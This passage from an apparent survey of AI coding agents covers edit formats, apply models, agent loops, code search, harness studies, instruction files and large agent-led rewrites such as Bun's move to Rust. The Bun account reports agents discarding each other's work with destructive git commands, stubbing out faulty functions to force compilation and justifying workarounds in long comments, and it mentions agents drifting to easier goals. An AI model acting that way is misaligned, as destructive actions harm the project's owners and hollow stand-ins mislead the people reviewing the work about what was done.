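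In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), Cheng, Cao and colleagues trained small open models on one edit format at a time. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved an average of 57.1% of tasks across five sets of results when it rewrote the whole file. It solved 33.2% with unified diffs that had line numbers and the usual context, and 37.7% when the lines in the prompt were also numbered. Quoting code to locate the edit, instead of using line numbers, raised the average to 54.4%. Rewriting the whole function around each change raised it to 57.3%, about the same as rewriting the file. Cheng and colleagues think loose fragments are unnatural output for a model trained on complete, well-formed code.

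They also trained models to choose between a diff and the whole file, whichever was shorter, and report savings of over 30% on long code. They give exact figures for 80 tasks of more than 300 tokens, or perhaps 30 lines. On these tasks, function rewrites combined with this choice cut the output from 648 to 482 tokens, or 26%, with no loss of accuracy. Ordinary source files are often longer, so the savings on them could well be larger. Models don't seem to make this choice well without training. GPT-5, given instructions and one example, picked the shorter format 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the small trained model.

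Coding agents adopted the same formats. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) reports that in February 2026, OpenAI's Codex used its own variety of diff, and Claude Code used search-and-replace with exact matching. A model can do badly with a format its vendor didn't train it on. Grok 4, for example, failed to produce a usable edit in Codex's format about half the time.

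_can1357 proposed a third way, in which the tool shows each line with a number and a short tag computed from its contents. The model identifies the line by both, and the tool rejects the edit if the tag no longer matches the line. This keeps edits short, as line numbers do, and catches numbers that are out of date. In a test of 16 models on bugs planted in one JavaScript project, tagged lines matched or beat search-and-replace for most models. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with Codex's format and 68.3% with tagged lines. _can1357 was testing their own format, and results from one JavaScript project are weak evidence about other languages, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain unless the edit format mattered.

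### A second model that applies the edit

Some editors avoid strict formats by using a second model to merge changes. The main model writes only the new code and marks unchanged parts with a comment such as "existing code". The second model, called an apply model, then receives this sketch and the original file and writes the complete new version. Such placeholder comments ruined files in 2023, but here the apply model replaces them with the original code.

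Cursor announced its apply model in May 2024, in a post titled *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second*. At that speed, a file of 100 lines takes about a second. According to Fireworks, the company that hosted the model, the developer pressed a "Play" button in the editor, and the model put the code from the conversation into the file. Fireworks also says that the model had 70 billion parameters and that Cursor trained it partly on synthetic examples of edits.

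The speed comes from speculative decoding. Most of the new file is identical to the old one, so the system uses the next stretch of the old file as a guess at the new text. The model can check many guessed tokens in one pass, and it only has to write token by token where the new file differs. Liu shows that a 7-billion-parameter model processed 512 known tokens about 90 times faster than it could write them one by one.

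Cursor kept its apply model private, and other companies began selling models for the same task. In July 2025, Morph offered one that ran at more than 4,500 tokens a second, according to its launch post, *Launch HN* by bhaktatejas922.

An apply model rarely fails to produce a file, but it can put the code in the wrong function or change a nearby line by mistake. These mistakes don't cause a failed-match error, so the developer has to catch them in the diff.

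### Accepting, rejecting and undoing

Composer and Copilot Edits show the proposed change inside the editor, with removed and added lines in different colours. The developer can accept or reject each change, each file or the whole set. Accepting only part of a set can break the program, for example if the model renames `round_cents` in `money.py` and updates `pricing.py` to match, but the developer rejects only one of the two changes.

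Aider works in the opposite order, writing edits straight into the files before the developer reviews them. According to Aider's introduction, it commits each set of changes with a descriptive message. The developer can then review the commit and type `/undo` to reverse it. Each request has its own commit, so a developer who finds a problem later can see which request caused it. The drawback is that nobody has to review a change before Aider commits it. Developers who only want an answer can use `/ask`, which doesn't change the files and which Willison came to prefer.

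Undo works well for these tools because they mostly change text. But once the developer has run the new code, restoring the old files won't recover a database record it deleted or recall an email it sent.

Developers also need a readable diff to review an edit. In October 2025, users complained on Cursor's forum, in *File edit card is pretty broken*, that the edit view for files of more than 1,000 lines showed the whole file as removed. One change appeared as seven lines added and 1,130 removed. A developer who sees this has to accept the change on trust or compare the files another way.

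### The missing cent, with chosen files

In the web shop, the result depends mostly on which files the developer adds. If they add `money.py` and describe the problem, the model can read the rounding rule and change it. The diff replaces one line, and anyone who knows the shop's rounding policy can check it in seconds. The checkout test passes, and invoices and refunds are correct too.

Suppose they add only `checkout.py`, where the failure shows up. The repository map may list `round_cents`, and a careful model will request `money.py`. A less careful one will change only `checkout.py`. It might stop using the shared total, recalculate the discounted price there and round half a cent up. The search text matches, so the edit applies cleanly, the test passes and the $4.35 mug still comes to $3.92.

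The customer with the $4.25 mug now pays $3.83 but gets an invoice for $3.82. The diff doesn't reveal the mismatch because it shows only `checkout.py`, and the invoice code is in a file that neither the developer nor the model has opened. To catch the mistake, the developer would have to ask why the total was originally wrong and follow the imports to `money.py`.

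## How does an agent search, edit and run code by itself?

A coding agent can follow the imports to `money.py` without a developer's help because its model can send the harness requests to search the project, open files and run commands.

### The agent loop

OpenAI has published a detailed account of the loop in Codex. As Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains, the harness starts by assembling a prompt from several parts:

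- general instructions, which come with Codex and differ from model to model
- definitions of the tools the model may use
- permission rules, such as which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the developer first
- project instructions, which the harness collects from several places, with the more specific ones later
- the current folder and the type of shell (the program that runs typed commands)
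- the developer's request

A tool definition gives the tool's name, what it does and what information a call must contain. In shortened form, the definition of Codex's main tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "shell",
  "description": "Runs a shell command and returns its output",
  "parameters": {
    "command": "the command to execute",
    "workdir": "the folder to run it in",
    "timeout_ms": "how long to wait"
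  }
}
```

To read a file, the model writes a tool call that names `shell` and gives the command `cat money.py`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The whole loop fits in a few lines:

```
prompt = instructions + tool definitions + permission rules
         + project instructions + request
repeat:
    reply = model(prompt)
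    add reply to prompt
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the developer and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = carry out the call, if the rules allow it
        add result to prompt
```

The model picks every step based on the results of the earlier ones, and the program itself contains no procedure for fixing bugs. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, which would be very expensive without prompt caching.

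The model also controls when the loop stops. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. That reply is often a short message that the work is finished, but the loop doesn't check whether this is true.

### The missing cent, in eight tool calls

Suppose the web shop's developer tells an agent that the checkout test fails and asks it to fix the cause. A typical run might go like this:

| | Tool call | Result |
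|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pytest tests/test_checkout.py` | The test fails: it expected 3.83 and got 3.82 |
| 2 | `cat checkout.py` | The total comes from `order_total` in `cart.py` |
| 3 | `grep -rn "round" .` | `money.py` defines `round_cents`; pricing, invoices and refunds call it |
| 4 | `cat pricing.py` | `discounted_price` rounds with `round_cents` |
| 5 | `cat money.py` | The function uses `ROUND_HALF_EVEN` |
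| 6 | Edit `money.py`: replace `ROUND_HALF_EVEN` with `ROUND_HALF_UP` | The harness has changed one line |
| 7 | `pytest tests/test_checkout.py` | The test passes |
| 8 | `pytest` | All the shop's tests pass |

In call 7, the agent checks its own edit by rerunning the test. With a chat window or a tool that only writes edits, a developer has to run the test and report the result. If the test had failed again, the agent could have gone back to searching without waiting for anyone.

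Call 3 matters almost as much because it led the agent to `money.py` without opening `cart.py`. It also listed the other callers, which showed that a change in `money.py` would affect invoices and refunds. But a model could still stop after call 2 and patch `checkout.py`. Because tests catch only the mistakes they cover, the whole suite would then pass unless some test compares an invoice with the checkout total.

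### Searching with commands or with an index

The `grep` command in call 3 prints every line that contains a given piece of text. According to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), most commercial agents search this way: the model tries a keyword, looks at the matching lines, revises its guess and searches again. The method needs no index and works in any programming language, even on unfinished code. It also searches the current files, including the agent's latest edits.

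Its weakness is that `grep` treats code as plain text, so the model has to search repeatedly to work out which function calls which, and it needs a word that appears in the code. An embedding search can find code without a matching word. In Cursor's example, a question about authentication leads to `middleware/session.ts`, a file in which the word "authentication" never appears.

Vendors that offer both kinds of search report very different gains from combining them. Cursor says adding semantic search to `grep` made answers to questions about a codebase 12.5% more accurate, with the largest improvement in projects of at least 1,000 files. The effect on everyday work seems smaller. In projects of that size, Cursor's users kept 2.6% more of the agent's code when semantic search was on, according to notes on a 2026 conference talk from AI Engineer. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster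 with semantic code search* (2026) reports that adding semantic search let Copilot's agent finish tasks in 2% less time, with no change in quality.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, investigated why embeddings do so well in search tests while agents manage with `grep`. They collected 1,265 descriptions of real changes to Python projects and, for each one, had every search method rank the project's files. For keyword search they used BM25, a standard formula that scores a file by the words it shares with the description and gives rare words more weight.

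Their measure, nDCG@10, is higher when the right files are nearer the top of the first ten results. If only one file is right and it appears at position r in the first ten, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. If it appears below tenth place, the score is 0.

| Source of the descriptions | Embeddings | Keywords | Keywords plus names guessed by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
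| Curated issue reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Pull requests from 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Pull requests from 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Pull requests from 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

For the last column, a language model generated likely function names, file names and error terms from the description, and the researchers added these to the keyword search. An agent does something similar when it turns "a cent off" into a search for "round". That probably explains why `grep` works better for agents than older search tests suggest. This method's lead over embeddings was statistically clear only for the curated reports. The model's training data may also have included these public projects, so guessing names in a company's private code could be harder.

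Xue and colleagues then tested an agent on 96 tasks with different search tools but the same model. The share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about four percentage points among a plain shell with `grep`, a keyword index, an embedding index and a program that chose among them. On 30 of the tasks, that share ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the model. The researchers did not test the resulting code, so these figures measure whether the agent edited the right files, not whether it fixed the problem.

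The best result for an index comes from *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The index combined embeddings, keywords and a graph of which functions call each other. The study tested one harness, SuperCoder, with and without the index, using Claude Opus 4.7 throughout. On 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, run three times, the share solved rose from 41.9% without the index to 50.4% with it.

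The researchers work for the company behind SuperCoder, but a more serious problem is that SuperCoder searched poorly without its index. The first five files it turned to included one that needed changing in 44.3% of tasks without the index and 84.5% with it. OpenCode, an open-source harness that searches with `grep`, reached 75.3%. OpenCode also solved 45.3% of the tasks, and the difference between that and SuperCoder's solve rate with the index could be due to chance. Some of the 8.5-point gain therefore probably came from making up for SuperCoder's weak ordinary search.

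An index is most likely to be worth having in a large project where requests rarely use the same words as the code. If both keyword and embedding search are available, there is little reason to use only one. In tests by Xue and colleagues, merging the two ranked lists scored 0.609, compared with 0.550 for embeddings alone and 0.507 for keywords alone. No method they tried could predict which search would do better on a given request.

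### Why tool design mattered in 2024

Early models needed a lot of help to use a computer. The best-known evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects, in which an agent solves a task if its change makes hidden tests pass. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that a language model is a new kind of computer user and needs its own interface, as people need code editors. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the SWE-agent system solved 12.5% of the tasks. The best earlier system, which retrieved files once and wrote a patch, had solved 3.8%.

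SWE-agent replaced many ordinary shell commands with a few simple ones. Its search command returned at most 50 results and asked for a narrower search if there were more. Its file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time. Its edit command replaced a range of lines, showed the new text straight away and rejected edits that broke the syntax. To see which of these mattered, Yang and colleagues changed one at a time on a set of 300 tasks:

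| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| As designed | 18.0% |
| Without the edit command | 10.3% |
| Without the syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Without the special search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All old command output stays in the prompt | 15.0% |

An agent with only the ordinary shell solved 11.0%. Agents did worse with a search that showed one match at a time than with no special search, because the model kept moving to the next match until it used up its budget or its context window. That search suited a person, who would have stopped after a few matches. The syntax check helped because mistakes led to more mistakes. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually leading to a successful edit, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

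A difference of three points on 300 tasks is only nine tasks, so the smaller effects in the table may be due to chance. The drops of six to eight points are more convincing.

### What simpler harnesses showed

Members of the same team later released mini-SWE-agent, which drops nearly all of this and gives the model only a shell. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in SWE-agent with its richer tools. The newer Gemini 3 Pro solved 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in Google's own harness, a gap of only two points.

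The clearest evidence that elaborate tools have become less important comes from Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). In one test, they ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, of which it normally solves 35 or 36. Removing the file-editing tools changed the result by at most one task, as did going back to a year-old release of Claude Code.

Removing the shell had no larger effect, which is surprising because agents normally run tests through it. A very strong model may often write a correct fix for these well-known Python projects without running it. But with only 45 tasks, a moderate benefit from running the code could easily go undetected, and the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar private code.

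Other work also favours small tool sets. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a full set of file, search and web tools with a shell alone. According to Liu and Han's summary, capable models did as well with the shell alone, and at lower cost. One likely reason is that models are trained on a huge number of shell commands, so the prompt doesn't have to explain a new tool. With every call, mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code.

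How a harness delivers results to the model can still matter a great deal. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 116 questions about long records of past conversations. Codex with GPT-5.4 got 93.1% right when the harness put `grep` results straight into the prompt, but only 55.2% when it saved the same results to a file for the model to open. The test didn't involve code, but any harness could add the same extra step.

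### How much of the progress came from models

Separating the effect of the model from that of the harness requires keeping one of them fixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. Better tools can't explain that 29-point gain, since the agent had only a shell in both cases.

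*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) ran the reverse experiment, keeping the model fixed while the harness changed. It tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a terminal agent from Alibaba. Token use nearly doubled over those releases, but the agent solved no more tasks overall.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated the two contributions from public leaderboards ("scaffold" is another word for harness). The method comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. If p is the chance that an agent solves a task, then

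log(p / (1 − p)) = model + harness + pairing − difficulty of the task

The pairing term captures the effect of a harness suiting some models better than others. Most models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard appear in only one harness, so the model's effect on the score can't be separated from the harness's. Bulut therefore focused on 35 runs in which ten models and ten harnesses overlapped. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the model's share could be from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in the terminal, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

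Such shares depend on which systems are compared, and a leaderboard that mixes weak old models with strong new ones will make the choice of model look more important. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) provides a check by running three recent open models in three harnesses on the same 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a task was solved, about nine times the 0.3% explained by the choice of harness. Differences between tasks explained far more than either.

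Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of the outcomes, and so did switching to another harness. Switching to another model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

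Some studies have found much larger harness effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

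These results are compatible with the others if a bad harness can hurt performance far more than a good one can improve it. A harness built for general tasks may handle code badly, and one with a faulty connection to the benchmark can fail almost completely. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Mature harnesses can also have gaps. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by eight to nine points on the 445 tasks, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. The best harness for one model may therefore not be the best for another, even among well-made ones.

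Most of the recent gain therefore seems to have come from models, though the contributions of model and harness aren't entirely separate. Model makers now train their models to use tools, so some of what SWE-agent had to provide in 2024 has become part of the model. Training a model for one harness can also make it perform worse in others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points when used with another.

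### Project instruction files

An agent starts each new conversation knowing nothing about the team's habits. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md give it that information, because the harness adds their text to the prompt automatically. For the web shop, the file might contain:

```
- Install packages with uv, not pip.
- Round half a cent up everywhere, and only in money.py.
- Run the whole test suite before you finish.
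```

The second line says something that the code can't, namely which rounding rule the shop wants.

Over 60,000 public repositories have an instruction file for agents, and makers of agents recommend them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The study ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written instruction files. It compared runs with no file, with a file the agent had generated, and, for the new tasks, with the developers' own file.

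Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and 2% on the new ones, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%, respectively. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%. None of these changes in success rate was large enough to rule out chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents had read the files and mostly followed the instructions in them. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more files, which explains much of the extra cost. The repository overview that many files include didn't help. Agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as agents without one, which makes sense, since an agent can usually learn the same thing from a few searches.

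*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had only 17 tasks, too few to reliably detect even a 30-point improvement, so it adds little to the larger study. Its account of the failures is more useful. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agent had made a programming mistake or chosen the wrong design, which more information about the project would not have prevented.

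In one of Khatri's three repositories, the instruction file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67 and finished about a quarter sooner. This comes from a handful of tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards. But Khatri cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files reduced running time and output. Whether a file saves or costs money probably depends on whether it helps the agent avoid slow work or gives it more to do.

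Both experiments judged the code by tests, which can't show whether it followed the team's conventions. A team may reasonably want a file just to get the agent to follow them. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that the project's ordinary documentation doesn't cover. The evidence so far favors a short file with a few rules like the three above over a long description of the repository.

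### Compaction

Each tool call adds its output to the prompt, so a long task eventually fills the context window. Mini-SWE-agent has no way to free up space, so it stops. In one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, a full context window ended 11 of its 45 attempts, while Claude Code and OpenCode, which compact the conversation, lost at most one that way. Compaction would not have made most of the 11 succeed, because most were on tasks that the other two harnesses also failed.

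Codex compacts the conversation automatically once it passes a set number of tokens. Bolin explains that in an early version, the developer typed `/compact` and the model wrote a summary that replaced the conversation. Codex now gets a shorter list of items from OpenAI's servers instead. One of them is encrypted and, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of what came before. Bolin gives no measurements of how much it preserves, and a developer can't read the item to check.

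Removing old material can improve an agent's work. SWE-agent did better when it reduced all but the last five command outputs to one line each. Lewis (2026) tested a similar idea in *Same Model, Different Harness*, using a context window of 20,480 tokens, far smaller than most current models have. The harness shortened older tool results as the window filled, and also stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With both changes, the same model solved 72 of 169 tasks instead of 43, so the gain can't be attributed to the shortening alone.

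The risk depends on where the lost information came from. If compaction drops the contents of `money.py` or the result of a failed test, the agent can reopen the file or rerun the test. But suppose the developer asked the agent to leave `refunds.py` alone because another team was working on it, and that request exists only in the conversation. If the summary omits it, the agent may later edit the file with no sign that anything was lost. The agent may also retry a repair it had already rejected if the summary leaves that out. For a long task, it is safer to record such requests and decisions in a file that the agent can reread.

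## What changes when agents run for days or in teams?

A developer can watch an agent make the eight tool calls that fix the missing cent, but few people could usefully watch thousands of calls, and trying would leave no time for other work. For longer jobs, a developer can hand over the task and check the result when the agent finishes. Developers can also run many agents at once. In 2026, engineers did both to rewrite programs of several hundred thousand lines.

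### Remote agents, parallel agents and subagents

A remote agent works on a cloud machine that has its own copy of the repository. The developer describes a task, and the agent runs the usual loop, then submits a pull request. One person can start several tasks this way and do something else in the meantime. The team behind Microsoft's .NET programming platform tried this for ten months. Microsoft reports that Copilot's remote agent opened 878 pull requests in the `dotnet/runtime` repository and that the team merged 535 of them.

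A remote machine may lack something the project needs to build or run its tests. In daily.dev's summary of the .NET team's account, the agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% with proper setup instructions. The instructions probably don't explain the whole increase, since the models and the team's choice of tasks may also have improved in those months. A remote agent also works without anyone there to correct it, so if it misunderstands the request at the start, the developer may not find out until the pull request arrives.

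Agents working in parallel need separate working copies, because two agents in the same folder can overwrite each other's files. Git, the program most developers use to record changes, can create extra working copies called worktrees, which have their own files but share one history. The agents' changes still have to work together when they are combined.

Git reports a conflict if two changes touch the same lines, but it doesn't detect when changes in different files clash. Suppose one agent corrects `round_cents` in the web shop's `money.py`. Another agent, working on a complaint about invoices, changes the invoice code to add a cent wherever the old rule rounded half a cent down. Each fix works by itself, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. Together they add one cent too many, so the invoice for the $4.25 mug comes to $3.84. The agents have also duplicated work, because neither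 had any information about what the other was doing.

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts with a tool call. It has its own context window and returns a short report, so what it reads doesn't fill the main agent's window. In the web shop, a subagent could open every file that calls `round_cents` and report back in three lines. In January, GitHub (2026) added subagents to Copilot CLI for exploring code and running tests, and several can run at once.

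Information can get lost between a main agent and a subagent. The subagent doesn't receive the developer's instruction to leave `refunds.py` alone unless the main agent passes it on, and the main agent can't see what the subagent leaves out of its report.

Long runs also give agents more time to drift from the goal, for example by settling for an easier one. One remedy is to write the goal down and have another agent check the work against it. In a demonstration that OpenAI hosted, an engineer had Codex rewrite Bazel Diff, a tool that works out which parts of a project need rebuilding. Codex kept a long-term plan, started subagents and created a "watchdog" agent to keep the work in line with the requirements.

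### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust between May 3 and May 14, 2026, with one engineer supervising. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and many of Bun's bugs came from memory that the program released twice, too early or never. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

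The work went in stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. They translated all 1,448 files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of the new code worked yet.
4. They fixed about 16,000 errors that the compiler reported.
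5. They got simple commands to run, and then the test suite.

At the peak, 64 agents worked at once, 16 in each of four worktrees. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the diff and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

In one case, the new code set a library to close a connection later but released the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the memory after it had been released, then released it a second time. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewing agent caught the mistake.

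Bun's test suite was the main standard of correctness. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. After the first full run on Bun's test servers, agents cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the rewrite only when every test passed on every platform, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted tests to make that happen.

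About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began interfering with each other's work. One set aside uncommitted changes with `git stash`, another brought stashed changes back, and a third ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted work. Giving every agent its own worktree would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned all Git commands except those that commit a specific file and divided the agents among the four worktrees.

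In a later, clear case of drift, agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins after being told to get the code to compile. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

Running the tests also crashed the machine several times, even after Sumner limited the resources they could use. Some of the tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes.

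Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and, when something went wrong, changing their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Sumner also compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side and checked that the tests were really running. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it.

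The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things the rewrite broke), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an `assert`, while Rust removes a `debug_assert!` and any code inside it from the released version. One of these checks contained a step that Bun needed, so the developers' version worked but the released version would not have.

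Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent left in place. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded. But the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, by Sumner's count.

The 11 days run until the tests passed and Sumner merged the code, not until a general release. On July 27, Lockwood (2026) found in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, when it normally had at least one a month. Open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Unfinished work was piling up, but these counts don't show how much of it was related to the rewrite.

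But the new version was already in wide use by then. Claude Code had run on it since June 17, according to Sumner, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased version's number inside an installed copy of Claude Code. With that many users, someone would probably have run into any serious faults in the parts of Bun that Claude Code relies on, but it doesn't use all of Bun.

### GitHub Copilot: one component at a time

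GitHub took a slower route with Copilot's agent harness, which Copilot CLI and several code editors share. The harness was written in TypeScript and needed a separate program, Node.js, to run. GitHub wanted a version that other software could include directly.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises the account by Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the rewrite. In about three and a half months, agents wrote most of a Rust codebase of more than 800,000 lines. Toub reported working on it for roughly three weeks and using around $120,000 in tokens, and estimated that before agents a whole team would have needed a year or two.

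Bun's agents translated everything before any of it worked, but Toub's replaced one component per pull request in the main version of the code. GitHub published 135 releases during the rewrite. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team used an interface that lets Node.js programs call Rust code, so old and new parts could work together. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it needs temporary connecting code. But it let Copilot's developers keep adding features, and it probably made faults easier to trace to the component that had just changed.

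The old program defined what the new one should do, and the team relied on automated tests and human review to check the new one. GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents" in its publicity, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programming languages. Nobody read all of the Rust. The rewrite came in 128 pull requests averaging more than 6,000 lines each, so reviewers had to depend heavily on the tests.

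Such tests can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down, which Engineer's Codex considers the main weakness of rewrites by agents. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new harness was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when run as a separate program and 6 to 21 times as fast when run inside another program. In early October, GitHub still left the faster arrangement optional.

### Stripe: agents for routine work

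Most teams rarely do rewrites. The payments company Stripe uses remote agents, which it calls minions, for ordinary changes. According to Stripe's *Minions*, its engineers merge more than 1,300 pull requests a week in which agents wrote all the code, and people review every one. The number was just over 1,000 in Stripe's earlier post on the system, and InfoQ (2026) reported the higher figure in March.

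A typical run works like this:

1. An engineer describes the task in a Slack message.
2. The agent gets a fresh cloud machine with a recent copy of Stripe's code, ready within ten seconds.
3. The agent makes the change.
4. An ordinary program checks the code for style and common mistakes, and another step uploads the change.
5. Stripe's servers run the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million.
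6. If tests fail and no automatic fix exists, the agent gets one more try.
7. The engineer gets the result, whether or not the second test run passes.

Steps 4 and 5 don't depend on a model's judgment, so the agent can't skip them. Stripe limits the agent to two rounds of tests because it found that further attempts bring diminishing returns. The machines have no access to customer data or live services, so agents can work without asking permission for each command.

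Stripe had built these machines and most of the tests for its human engineers, long before coding agents existed. A company without them couldn't expect similar results just by buying an agent. The figure of 1,300 counts only merged pull requests, so it doesn't measure the agents' success rate, and a pull request can change as little as a single line.

### How far do the rewrites generalise?

In the Bun and Copilot projects, agents could look at the old program whenever it was unclear what the new one should do. Most programming tasks have no such reference, because their purpose is to make the software do something it doesn't do yet.

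Copying also preserves mistakes. If agents translated the web shop into Rust and treated the old program as correct, the new one would still charge $3.82 for the $4.25 mug. Bun's agents copied an error from the Zig code that could make the program write just past the end of a list. The error was found only because the temporary value made that part of the code reachable, and Rust stopped the program there.

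Even when agents have an old program to copy, checking the new one can take longer than writing it. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting the service through which customers' programs reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the service's central part in about a week, but passing the tests wasn't enough to justify the switch, because users of a live service often depend on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic checked the new service against the existing one, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

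In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) had a model translate Codex CLI from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used public agent benchmarks to guide the improvements. The new agent could solve benchmark tasks about as well as the old one even if some commands or settings worked differently.

Agents can also build large programs from nothing. OpenAI describes a product with no human-written code that began as an empty repository. Five months later it had about a million lines, from roughly 1,500 pull requests, with three engineers directing Codex at first. Bun's agents produced a similar amount of code in 11 days. The projects used different models and numbers of agents, so OpenAI's lack of a specification can't explain the whole difference in speed. But engineers building a new product have to decide what it should do as they go, and adding agents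 doesn't make those decisions for them.

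## How often is the code correct and fit to merge?

Sumner merged the Bun rewrite when every test passed on every platform. Most research on coding models also counts a change as correct if it passes a set of tests. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also care whether the change is readable, fits the surrounding code and does only what the task called for. Models meet the maintainers' standard much less often than they pass the tests.

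### From single functions to whole repositories

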